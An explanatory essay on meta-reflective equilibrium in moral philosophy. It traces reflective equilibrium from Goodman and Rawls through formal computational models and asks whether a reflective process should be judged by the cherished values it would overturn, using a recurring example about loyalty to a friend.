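# Meta-reflective equilibrium: judging a process of moral reflection by the values it would change

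## What meta-reflective equilibrium is

Meta-reflective equilibrium is the practice of testing a way of reflecting on one's values against the values it would change. People reflect on what they care about in many ways, such as comparing cases, looking for a principle, dropping opinions they cannot defend, and talking to people who disagree. Someone may trust one of these methods and then find that it would lead them to give up something they hold dear. In meta-reflective equilibrium, they count that loss against the method, while allowing that the loss may prove justified on closer examination. The topic belongs to moral philosophy and concerns how much authority reflection has over the person who does it.

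In outline, a person endorses reflective process X, learns that X would make them give up cherished value Y, and must decide what to conclude. A *reflective process* is a particular way of bringing judgments and principles into agreement, with its own starting judgments, weights, order of steps and stopping point. A *cherished value* is something the person holds firmly now and would regard as a loss if they gave it up.

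Suppose that Anna has a friend from school, Tom, who has become difficult company and is often short of money. She visits him most months, and she would lend to him before she lent to a stranger in somewhat greater need. When Anna thinks about ethics, she writes down her opinions on a range of cases, crosses out those in which she has a personal stake, finds the simplest principle that fits the rest, and gives up whatever contradicts it. This routine once led her to drop the belief that her compatriots deserve more help than foreigners do, and she is glad it did. Now she works out where the same routine would take her on friendship. She would conclude that everyone's interests count equally and that Tom has no claim on her beyond his need, and she would not miss her old view.

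Anna could give up her loyalty to Tom because the process she endorses rejects it, or she could refuse to question the loyalty and abandon the process. But she might instead re-examine the process with her loyalty in mind, and notice that discarding every opinion in which she has a personal stake removes nearly everything she thinks about Tom before she starts comparing cases. That step is a sensible guard against self-dealing, but it is much less clear that it makes sense for friendship, and she would hardly have questioned it if she did not care about him. She may then revise the step and keep the rest of the process, or she may examine the step closely, find it sound, and decide that her loyalty was favouritism all along. Meta-reflective equilibrium is reasoning of this kind, in which both the process and the value are open to revision.

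### Reflective equilibrium from Goodman to Daniels

The term "meta-reflective equilibrium" builds on *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after the person has revised each in the light of the other. Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, described this pattern before it had a name, though he was writing about inference rather than ethics. We defend an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and Goodman argued that the rules are valid because they match the inferences people actually make and accept. If a rule permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, we amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend, we reject the inference. He granted that this "looks flagrantly circular" but called the circle virtuous, because in his view the agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification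 either needs. He compared it with defining a word. We base the definition on usage, then use it to settle unclear cases, and sometimes let it override usage, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales.

John Rawls brought the idea into moral philosophy and named it. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) looked for principles that would describe a person's sense of justice, much as a grammar describes a native speaker's ability to recognise well-formed sentences. He started from *considered judgments*, the ones people make under conditions that favour judging well. We can set aside judgments that we make hesitantly, in fear or distress, or when we stand to gain or lose from the answer. (Anna's habit of crossing out opinions in which she has a personal stake is a stricter version of this last filter.) In a 1974 address, *The Independence of Moral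 Theory*, Rawls allowed considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to first principles.

Someone who meets an appealing theory of justice may revise their judgments to fit it. Rawls thought this especially likely when they can explain why their earlier judgment went astray and can accept the new one. The best account of a person's sense of justice therefore matches the judgments they hold after weighing rival theories, rather than simply the ones they began with. These are their judgments in reflective equilibrium. Rawls treated even the firmest convictions, such as the condemnation of religious intolerance or racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points", which he expected a theory to fit but which argument could still change. Anna's loyalty to Tom has roughly this standing for her at the start.

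How far argument may move such convictions depends on how much the person considers. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, they consider only principles close to what they already think and smooth out the irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they consider many rival principles and the arguments for them, and their sense of justice may then shift radically. Rawls thought the wide form was the one that matters for moral philosophy. Ideally, the person would consider every principle they might plausibly adopt and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this ideal, so he compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals.

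Mikhail (2011) traces the history of the distinction in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*. It is implicit in Rawls's 1971 book and explicit in his 1974 address, and Norman Daniels developed it in detail in a 1979 article. Mikhail also argues that readers too often mistake Daniels's version for Rawls's, even though Rawls's account is partly psychological and Daniels's is deliberately not.

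Daniels's version has three parts: considered judgments, principles, and background theories, such as a theory of what persons are or of morality's role in society. As Carl Knight explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels required the background theories to support the principles on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments the principles already fit. Without this requirement, the wide form would add nothing to the narrow one. Anna might defend a principle of loyalty with a theory on which a long shared history partly makes people who they are. The theory adds support for the principle if she has separate grounds for the theory, perhaps from psychology, but not if she believes it only because she is sure that Tom has a claim on her, since she would then be counting the same conviction twice.

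Philosophers disagree about how much protection the starting convictions deserve. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, so a person should not abandon them without a reason. Michael DePaul gives them no priority over later convictions, so a reader whom Marx or Nietzsche converts may discard most of what they began with. Knight, in the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds broad agreement that later judgments can override earlier ones, and says philosophers still dispute only whether the earlier ones get a weak presumption. On either view, Anna could lose her loyalty through wide reflective equilibrium, even if she cherishes it.

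The method also does not specify a single end point. Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists at all, whether a person has only one, and whether their initial judgments or the course of their reflection affect the equilibrium they reach. He set these questions aside as far beyond reach. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun call descriptions of the method fairly vague and offer a formal model built from an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. So a person who endorses reflective equilibrium in general has not yet said which reflective process they endorse, and the X in the case above has to be a particular process.

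### Evidence of value, or the source of it

Suppose that Anna completes her routine and reaches agreement among her judgments and principles. She might take the result to be *evidence* of what is valuable, as a thermometer reading is fallible evidence of the temperature. Or she might take it to *constitute* what is valuable, as a club's vote makes somebody its chair. The vote can't be mistaken about who the chair is, because no earlier fact settled that.

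Both roles have had defenders. Moral realists hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Some, including David Brink and, more tentatively, Daniels, have held that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of such truths. In 1974 Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths, and he later claimed for his theory only the objectivity that its political purposes required. Thomas Scanlon, another defender of the method, argues in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a well-informed person may search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. Scanlon therefore does not think that reaching equilibrium is what makes a principle right, though other philosophers think it is for questions of value.

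If the result is evidence of what is valuable for Anna, she can compare her confidence that Tom has a claim on her with her confidence in the routine. If the first is greater, the conflict is evidence against the routine, just as a reading of thirty degrees in a snowfall is evidence that a thermometer is broken. On the constitutive view she cannot argue like this, because there is no fact about what is valuable for her, apart from the result, that the routine could have missed. Yet she still suspects that the routine is the wrong one because of what she would lose by following it. Meta-reflective equilibrium is most needed, and hardest to make sense of, on the constitutive view.

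The constitutive view here is *idealizing subjectivism*, on which the attitudes a person would have after some idealization procedure fix what is valuable for that person. An *idealization procedure* is any change meant to improve someone's actual attitudes, such as gaining full information or reflecting at length, and a reflective process is one kind. In the 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the view as holding that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, only if, *and because* the person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after idealization. A realist could accept everything but the "because" and say that fully informed people would value the right things because they would see what is valuable. An idealizing subjectivist holds instead that things are valuable for a person because that person would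 value them after idealization.

The view attracts people who doubt that value exists independently of minds but think people can be wrong about what to value. Such mistakes would be impossible if value simply followed a person's present wants, but idealization allows the two to differ. Carlsmith gives several examples. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness, and he would stop caring about it in that way if he knew. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets round the circle. Harriet has a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and wishes she did not have it. In each case the person's present attitudes seem mistaken in some way, and the idealizing subjectivist can identify the mistake by appealing only to that person's own psychology. The view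 also ties value closely to what motivates people, and it fits the ordinary habit of asking "what would I think if I understood this better?"

Alfred's mistake is simpler than Harriet's, if hers is a mistake at all, because he has an aim and a false belief about what would serve it. Harriet has no false belief to correct, and calling her wish an error gives one of her attitudes precedence over another. Carlsmith contrasts human beings with an imaginary robot that has the instruction to maximise paperclips written into it. One could give such a robot more knowledge and check that its aim stayed the same. People have no such built-in instruction, and their aims are tangled and partly in conflict. The idealization procedure is supposed to produce the coherent values that they lack. On this view, the values that count are the ones the procedure produces, so nobody can require it to leave the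 person's values as they were.

We still need a way to tell good procedures from bad ones, because brainwashing changes attitudes too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealization procedure includes reading the novel, egoism is right for her. Otherwise, the novel is a danger to avoid. In either case, she would say after reading it that it had opened her eyes.

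### Where the phrase comes from

Carlsmith considers three ways of picking the procedure and finds problems with all of them. He uses the phrase "meta-reflective equilibrium" when discussing the second.

One could look for a privileged procedure that needs no support from anybody's attitudes. Full information is the candidate he finds most compelling. But a person who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different values, and knowing everything about the world would still not tell someone with conflicting aims which to prefer. Naming reflective equilibrium as the procedure does not help much, because somebody has to decide how to weigh a principle's simplicity against its fit with intuition, and it is hard to see what fact could settle that.

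A subjectivist could more naturally appeal to the person's actual attitudes and use whichever procedure they endorse. Carlsmith has three objections to this. First, people may be as divided about procedures as they are about everything else, in which case the appeal yields no answer, just as telling a group split over voting rules to vote with the best rule doesn't help it. Second, the appeal ranks a person's *procedural attitudes*, meaning attitudes about how their values should be formed, tested or revised, above their *object-level values*, such as a friend's welfare. It is not obvious why the procedural attitudes should take priority, since both belong to the same person. He thinks this objection may be minor. Third, the appeal makes the endorsed procedure infallible, because the procedure is used to judge everything else the person cares about and the person has nothing left with which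 to judge it.

Carlsmith illustrates this last objection with a reflective process, X, and a value, Y. Someone who endorses X and learns that their idealized self would give up Y need not give it up too. They can question X because it leads to the loss of Y, and so use the rest of what they care about to judge whether the process should have authority. Carlsmith thinks that this is closer to how people actually doubt and examine themselves. He adds that, even with full information, he could imagine setting up a "moral parliament", an assembly of representatives for different moral outlooks, and worrying that he had designed it wrongly. Knowing what it would decide would not remove the worry. Anna is in the same position, since she knows exactly where her routine leads and still has to decide whether to follow it.

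The remaining option is to appeal to the person's *idealized* attitudes, so that the right procedure is the one they would choose if they were more ideal. Stated this simply, the proposal is circular, because the right kind of idealization would also be the one they would choose if idealized. Requiring a process to be *self-ratifying*, or endorsed by the values it produces, rules out too little, because a brainwasher who makes someone devoted to paperclips can probably also make them grateful for the treatment.

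Meta-reflective equilibrium enters Carlsmith's essay as part of a limited objection. The objection gives a reason not to treat a person's endorsement of a procedure as infallible, but it does not show that the value the procedure threatens should win. Carlsmith mentions the phrase in passing, in a single sentence, and does not say how heavily the loss of a value should count or what to do if a revised process threatens another value. He concludes that no hypothetical self has final authority over the actual person, who has to choose which processes to defer to and how far.

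## The parts of a reflective process and how they change its result

Anna's doubt about her routine focused on one step, which removes every opinion in which she has a personal stake. Anyone who designs a reflective process makes many such choices, including which judgments to admit, how strongly the initial judgments resist change, how much weight to give a simple principle that fits the judgments badly, what to examine first, and when to stop. Any of these choices can determine whether a cherished value survives. Someone who learns that a process would lead them to abandon such a value can therefore ask which choice is responsible, and may reject that choice without giving up on reflection.

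### What goes in

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in the handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*, list the decisions that turn the general idea into a definite method. Eight of them have two options each:

- whether an individual or a group does the reflecting
- whether they start from considered judgments or from unreflective intuitions
- whether those judgments concern only particular cases or any level of generality
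- whether they test single principles or whole theories
- whether arguments from background theories count
- whether they filter out the judgments they think unreliable, or the ones that are unreliable in fact
- whether they adjust beliefs one at a time or compare whole systems for plausibility
- whether agreement alone justifies the result, or only agreement among judgments that had some credibility already

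Eight two-way choices give 256 versions of reflective equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä raise the total to 1,024 by adding four possible aims, such as justifying principles or finding out what people's moral convictions actually are. Some of these choices, including the last on the list, affect how far to trust a result, not the result itself. But the count also leaves out the order of steps, the stopping point and anything that comes in degrees, such as the weight of simplicity, so Anna could follow far more than 256 processes.

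The choice of filter matters most to her. If a filter should remove the judgments she thinks are unreliable, her routine meets that standard as long as she believes personal stakes distort judgment. If it should remove the judgments that are in fact unreliable, she could be wrong about her own filter. A personal stake may well distort what she thinks about her salary, but knowing Tom for years may let her see what she owes him. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think the factual version makes the method a somewhat more credible source of justified belief. They accept that, on this version, people can be mistaken about whether they have reached reflective equilibrium.

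Other filters have similar side effects. Joseph Raz objected to Rawls's exclusion of hesitant judgments, arguing that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Knight imagines a person with far-right commitments who also feels some weak, vague sympathy for equality and liberty. A filter on hesitant judgments would remove the opinions that might have found support from a principle and changed this person's mind. David Lewis thought that all our opinions should enter, whether firm or weak, and that philosophy should try to bring them into equilibrium. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath would instead exclude unjustified beliefs from the start. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium resist this because they think people should work out which beliefs are justified during reflection,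 with the relevant theories in view.

Background beliefs can also decide the outcome. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward and that we should respect people's economic choices unless they choose to harm others. The first principle she considers, that we should divide resources to maximise total well-being, conflicts with both beliefs. But Oona also thinks that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. If nobody is responsible for anything, it looks reasonable to give up those two beliefs, and her remaining beliefs fit together neatly with the well-being principle.

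Oona reaches a different result because of one further belief, that calm reflection is a good guide to moral truth while metaphysics lies beyond human reason. This makes her more willing to revise her views on free will than her views on justice. She adopts a principle of fair access to social advantage, under rules that do the most for the worst off, and keeps a version of both threatened beliefs. She now believes that hard work *entitles* people to a reward, and that we may interfere with economic choices when they create enough inequality to undermine equal opportunity. If she had trusted metaphysics more, she could have reflected just as carefully and lost a value that has nothing to do with metaphysics.

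### A formal model of the adjustment

When a judgment and a principle conflict, the usual descriptions of the method don't specify which should be revised. Beisbart and colleagues decide this with exact rules that a computer can follow. In their model, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences, each with its negation, and a fixed set of valid arguments connects some sentences to others. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain contradictions that only an argument reveals. The *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

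Three measures, each running from 0 to 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The agent adds up penalty points: one for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each sentence the theory entails but on which the agent has no view. *Faithfulness* measures how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones, with one point for each initial commitment the agent has reversed or dropped and none for new commitments. In both cases, the agent divides the points by the number of sentences in the pool (counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1:

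account or faithfulness = 1 − (penalty points ÷ number of sentences)²

*Systematicity* rewards a theory for deriving a lot from a little:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the theory's content)²

A theory with a single principle always scores 1, and an empty theory scores 0. The overall score is a weighted sum of the three measures, with weights that add up to 1:

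score = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The agent starts with some initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. It adopts the theory that scores highest given its current commitments, then the commitments that score highest given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always stops.

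Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to a small example from the literature on trolley cases, the puzzles about whether someone may kill one person to save five. The agent starts with three convictions:

- A judge must not get an innocent woman executed on a false charge, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
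- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The pool also contains the general principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. This principle entails the convictions about the judge and the bridge and contradicts the conviction about diverting the trolley. Freivogel uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

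At the first step, the agent could turn all three convictions into principles. This theory fits the commitments almost perfectly, but it needs three principles to entail four sentences, so its systematicity is only 0.75 and its total score is 0.909. A theory with only the general principle contradicts one conviction, which lowers account to 0.894, but its systematicity is 1 and its total is 0.942, so the agent adopts it. At the second step, the agent could keep the conviction about diverting the trolley, which contradicts the theory, for a score of 0.966. Reversing the conviction scores 0.994, so the agent reverses it. Another round changes nothing, and the agent now believes that the bystander must let the five workmen die. The weights that Beisbart and colleagues used produce the same result.

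Two features of the model help explain why the agent so easily gives up the conviction that the bystander may divert the trolley. First, the model squares the fraction of commitments lost. Losing one conviction in a pool of four sentences reduces faithfulness by (1/4)², or 0.0625, and because faithfulness has a weight of 0.10, the agent's overall score falls by only about 0.006. An isolated loss has even less effect in a larger pool. Second, the model doesn't represent how firmly the agent holds a commitment, so a conviction the agent would never willingly give up counts as much as a passing opinion. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that adding weights for individual commitments would be straightforward, but they left them out to keep the model simple.

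This gives Anna a reason to check how a process counts losses before she accepts its recommendations. The basic model would represent her loyalty to Tom as one sentence among many. If she lost that loyalty by following these rules, part of the reason would be a simplification that nobody had proposed as a view about friendship.

### How the weights decide

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a person can end up in one of two states. In end state A, they keep a cherished value Y but have a more complicated theory that doesn't quite fit everything they think. In end state B, they give up Y and gain a simple theory that fits all their remaining commitments.

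| Invented example | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state A (keeps Y) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.655 | 0.89 |
| End state B (gives up Y) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.905 | 0.75 |

With the weights from the 2021 paper, B wins comfortably because more than half of the score depends on systematicity. With most of the weight on faithfulness, A wins. The person has the same commitments, the same two theories and the same arguments in both columns, so the difference in weights alone determines whether the person keeps Y.

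We can also calculate the weights at which the verdict changes. B scores 0.2 higher than A on account and 0.4 higher on systematicity, but 0.4 lower on faithfulness. Y therefore survives when the weight of faithfulness is greater than the weight of systematicity plus half the weight of account. If the weight of account stays at 0.35, Y survives only if faithfulness has a weight above 0.4125. Y would survive at a weight of 0.42 but not at 0.40, and it would be hard to explain why 0.42 is reasonable and 0.40 is not.

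The result of the trolley example depends on the weights in the same way. With weights of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the theory that lists all three convictions scores higher than the general principle at the first step, 0.973 to 0.968, so the agent keeps their conviction about diverting the trolley.

In some versions of the model, the result depends even more sharply on the weights. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants with a wide range of weights and starting points. In two of the variants, penalties count in proportion instead of being squared. Freivogel and Cacean proved that in these two, the best states keep every initial commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account. If account has more weight, the best states always have a theory that matches the commitments exactly, and they may drop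 initial commitments. A small change in the weights that makes account outweigh faithfulness can therefore remove a guarantee that Y will survive.

Beisbart and colleagues describe several possible sources for the weights without choosing between them. One set of weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium means, in which case researchers could look for the set that yields the most plausible results. The weights might depend on the topic. Or each person might be free to set their own. The method would then cover many ways people change their minds, but it would give little specific advice and may look arbitrary. They also point out that giving faithfulness more weight makes the process more conservative, so critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative are objecting to some settings of the weights.

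Baumberger and Brun describe the same tension in words in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*. They say that a position in reflective equilibrium balances a "conservative" pull from the commitments a person brings to the inquiry against a "progressive" pull from goals such as simplicity, precision and breadth. How much each goal should count depends on what the inquiry is for. A researcher who wants to understand the basic mechanisms of social segregation can use a simple model that covers many cases, while someone who wants to predict segregation in a particular district needs a detailed one. Similarly, a simple rule might be very useful to Anna if she were dividing a charity's money among strangers who could ask for reasons, but it is less obvious why she needs one to decide how often to visit Tom.

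Baumberger and Brun also think that people can adjust the weights while reflecting. Someone may begin by insisting on precision, discover what they must give up for it, and accept less of it. People then work out the exact balance among the goals through the inquiry and don't have to fix it in advance. On this view, Anna can give simplicity less weight after she sees what it would do to her friendship.

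Baumberger and Brun also restrict how far the goals can override the commitments. A person must be able to explain why they gave a commitment up, for example by showing what misled them into accepting it, and the result must still be a view about the same subject. If a theory approved of hurting others for one's own enjoyment, we would not consider it a theory of morality, however simple it was. The requirement does not protect any particular commitment, so Anna could still lose her loyalty, as long as she could explain why it had seemed right to her.

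### Where different starting points lead

The result depends on the initial judgments as well as the weights. One example in the 2021 paper uses two principles and five opinions, numbered 3 to 7. The first principle entails opinions 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. The second entails opinions 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. An agent who starts by accepting all five opinions and neither principle can reach two equally good end points. Under the first principle, the agent reverses opinion 6 and drops opinion 7. Under the second, the agent reverses opinion 4 and drops opinion 3. The initial opinions favour neither principle, and the program breaks ties at random, so chance determines whether the agent still accepts opinion 4 at the end.

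If the agent starts out rejecting opinion 6 instead of accepting it, the first principle fits better, so there is no longer a tie and the agent keeps opinion 4. Here, the agent's starting view on one question determines whether they keep their view on another, because the same principle applies to both.

Freivogel ran the model on a much larger scale to see how often agents reach the same result. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each with seven sentences and two random starting points, which made 26,000 setups. He counted a result only if no other state scored higher and the theory entailed exactly what the agent accepted. Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 reached at least one such result, and 10,440 of those reached only one. In the other 3,181, or 23 per cent of the 13,621, the same starting point, arguments and weights led to more than one.

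Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had a single result, and the two results matched in only 648 of them, about 27 per cent. But the process did reduce conflict. About 7 per cent of the paired starting points were consistent with each other, compared with 31 per cent of the paired results. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several views to be justified, but not just any view.

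A second set of simulations bears more directly on cherished values. For each of 30 sets of arguments, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, about 870 led to a result of the best kind. These results comprised only 22 distinct positions, so the process excludes a great deal. Yet for every sentence in all 30 sets, at least one of these positions included the sentence and at least one included its negation, so the starting point could determine whether the process accepted or rejected it.

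These percentages do not estimate how often real people would agree. The arguments were random strings of logic with no content, and Freivogel chose the weights by searching for ones that often produce good equilibria. Real topics are also far larger. A published reconstruction of just one well-known article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, while Freivogel and Cacean tested pools of only 12 to 18. The model's behaviour depended so heavily on the setup that they declined to draw general conclusions about its performance.

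*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports similar difficulties with a separate model, which simulated a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. The two models have different rules, but both suggest that bringing one's own judgments and principles into agreement is much easier than reaching the same equilibrium as somebody else.

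So when Anna learns that her routine ends in impartiality, she learns only where that routine leads from her starting point. Other careful ways of reflecting might lead elsewhere, and the simulations don't show how she should choose between them.

### The order of steps and the point of stopping

A process is *path-dependent* if its result depends on the route as well as on the starting point. In the example with two principles and five opinions, Beisbart and colleagues follow one run that shows how much can depend on when the agent stops. The agent first adopts a theory made up of the second principle and opinion 3, which the principle does not entail. The agent then reverses opinion 4 to make the commitments match the theory. The commitments and theory now agree completely, and it would be natural to stop, but the rules call for another round. The agent removes opinion 3 from the theory,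 because the gain in systematicity from having a single principle outweighs the slightly worse fit. The agent then drops opinion 3 from the commitments too, after which nothing further changes.

The score rises from 0.987, when the commitments and theory first agree, to 0.992 at the end. Somebody who valued opinion 3 could have kept it by stopping two steps earlier, with a score about 0.005 lower. The commitments and theory agree in both states, and the second state is better only on a scale that gives more than half its weight to systematicity.

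The model probably understates how much the result of reflection depends on the path taken. At each step the agent compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, and picks the best. As Freivogel notes, path dependence then comes only from ties, because the agent never changes beliefs one after another in an order that could affect the result. People cannot reflect like this, since a pool of 25 sentences gives roughly 850 billion sets of commitments to compare. They reflect piecemeal, and someone who gives up a judgment to resolve one conflict may never meet the later conflict in which that judgment would have been useful.

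Baumberger and Brun discuss another weakness of piecemeal reflection. A series of small improvements can end in a position that no further small change would improve, even though a much better position exists. To reach the better position, the person would have to accept a temporary setback, such as principles that fit their judgments worse than before. Anna might be stuck in this way. A principle that makes room for friendship may look clumsy when she first adds it, and she may need to make several more changes before her whole view improves. If her routine requires every step to be an improvement, she will reject the principle at once and never learn whether it would have led to a better view.

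The simulations give this worry some support. In the original 2021 study, the process reached a state with the highest possible score in 95 per cent of 500 runs with random starting points, and in 88 per cent of 500 runs with random weights. Freivogel and Cacean also tested versions in which the agent changes only one sentence at a time, which reached the best states less reliably on the whole and did worse as the number of sentences grew. Baumberger and Brun doubt that anyone could write exact adjustment rules that suit every subject. A person who follows a definite order could therefore reasonably have chosen a different one.

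Order can also affect people's judgments for reasons unrelated to the logic of adjustment. An *order effect* occurs when someone's judgment about a case depends on which cases they saw before it, and a *framing effect* occurs when it depends on how the same options are described. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers for both in a 2015 study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers were vulnerable to both effects, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced them. This gives reason to doubt that considered judgments are free of such influences, since professional philosophers are practised at making them.

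The finding concerns judgments about particular cases, which a reflective process starts from. It shows that asking people to reflect before they answer doesn't reliably remove order effects. But an experiment on how people answer set cases can't show whether these effects would survive a long inquiry, in which someone returns to the same cases over months, compares them with principles, and hears from people who met them in a different order. The effects might fade as the person compares each judgment with more of the others. They might also become entrenched, if an early judgment shapes the principle the person adopts and that principle then shapes every later judgment.

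Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that people can include psychology among their background theories and use it to correct their judgments. Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept the reply but think it offers limited support. Such correction helps people who know about an influence and consider it irrelevant, but people who have never heard of the influence will go on trusting the judgments it affects.

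Anna can at least check whether the order and wording of cases affect her judgments. Her routine does not specify which cases to consider first, and she has always begun with strangers in need. She could start again with cases about friends, or describe the same choice both as helping Tom and as passing over a stranger. If her judgments change, the order or wording was partly responsible for results she had attributed to her principles. This would not show that Tom has a special claim on her, because the judgments in his favour may be just as sensitive to the order as the judgments against.

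## Treating the endorsed process as the final authority

Anna might also decide that her routine needs no checking. She endorses this way of reflecting and it ends in impartiality, so she might conclude that Tom has no special claim on her, however strange that seems to her now. She would then be giving the routine *infallible procedural authority*, which a process has when its result cannot be mistaken because the result defines what is right for the person. An idealizing subjectivist can easily arrive at this position, because they recognise no independent fact that the routine could miss and nobody seems better placed than Anna to choose the routine.

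### When following a procedure makes the result right

While discussing how a society should share out income, Rawls drew a distinction that helps make this status precise. He asked whether we can say what the right result is without mentioning the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to produce it.

- In *perfect procedural justice*, we have an independent standard and a procedure that always meets it. Rawls's example is a group of people who want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, and since he wants as much cake as he can get, he cuts equal pieces.
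- In *imperfect procedural justice*, we have an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, yet a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.
- In *pure procedural justice*, we have no independent standard, but we have a fair procedure, and whatever comes of following it is fair too. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whoever has won.

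Following a procedure makes the result right only in pure procedural justice, such as a bet where the loser can't complain that the wrong person won if nobody cheated. A man convicted of a crime can still complain that the court reached the wrong verdict, even if nobody broke a rule.

The same practice can be pure on one theory and imperfect on another. Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income under just institutions as a pure case. A utilitarian judges every distribution by whether it produces the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and so regards the same institutions as imperfect means to a result that can be described without referring to them. Whether reflection on values is pure or imperfect also depends on the theory. A realist would consider Anna's routine imperfect, like a trial, but if she gives it infallible procedural authority, she treats it as pure, like a series of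 bets.

Rawls attached conditions to the pure case. The bets must offer no expected gain to either side, the players must enter them freely and under fair conditions, and nobody may cheat. So although the players have no standard for judging outcomes, they need one for judging procedures. Anna needs one too, and her endorsement of the routine is supposed to provide it. Rawls also accepted the outcome of a just social system only if it falls "within a certain range".

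Rawls also insisted that people must actually carry out a pure procedure for its result to count. Almost any distribution of cash could have come from a run of fair bets, so a man who has taken everyone's money can't defend himself by saying he could have won it fairly. This condition causes trouble for idealizing subjectivists, who appeal to reflection that nobody will ever complete. They can answer that they care about what a person *would* conclude, which is more definite than what the person *could* conclude. If a process leads from Anna's starting point to exactly one result, that result is settled whether or not she ever reaches it.

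This answer works only if the process has a single result, and Freivogel's simulations showed that it may have several. If Anna's routine could end in either loyalty or impartiality, depending on how she broke a tie, then the mere fact that she could reach impartiality doesn't give it authority over her. She would have to actually reflect and accept the result, so what is valuable for her would depend partly on luck.

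### Trusting a process, or promising to follow it

Someone can rely heavily on a process without thinking it infallible. Anna might follow her routine against her first opinion almost every time and still treat it as evidence. However confident she is in the routine, she can sensibly ask whether it has led her to the right conclusion. If the routine had infallible authority, she could ask only whether she had followed it correctly.

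Binding oneself to a process in advance also differs from treating it as infallible. Suppose a brother and sister both want their late mother's piano and agree to accept whatever their cousin decides. The cousin gives it to the brother. The sister's agreement gives her a reason to let him take it, but she can consistently believe that the cousin chose wrongly. Anna, who knows that she invents excuses about money, might similarly resolve to follow her routine for a year whatever she feels. She could then refuse Tom a loan to keep her resolution and still think she had treated him badly. If her routine had infallible authority, she would be wrong to think so.

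Even if Anna's routine is an infallible authority, she could misapply a step or wrongly predict where the routine leads. Carlsmith says many idealizing subjectivists seem to picture a person as already committed to a definite way of working out their values, which someone only needs to run to the end. Being unsure what to value would then be like being unsure of the answer to a long multiplication. Once Anna had finished her routine and checked her working, she would have nothing left to doubt.

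### An argument for giving it the last word

The best argument for infallible procedural authority starts from idealizing subjectivism and needs only a few steps:

1. What is valuable for a person depends on that person's attitudes.
2. The person's attitudes conflict, so they cannot all determine what is valuable.
3. Only the person's own procedural attitudes can settle the conflict without an outside standard.
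4. So the process the person endorses has the last word on what is valuable for them.

The argument is attractive because Anna endorses the routine herself, so it seems to leave her in charge. By contrast, if a neighbour tells her that loyalty matters more than impartiality, a subjectivist has to say that the neighbour is applying his own standard.

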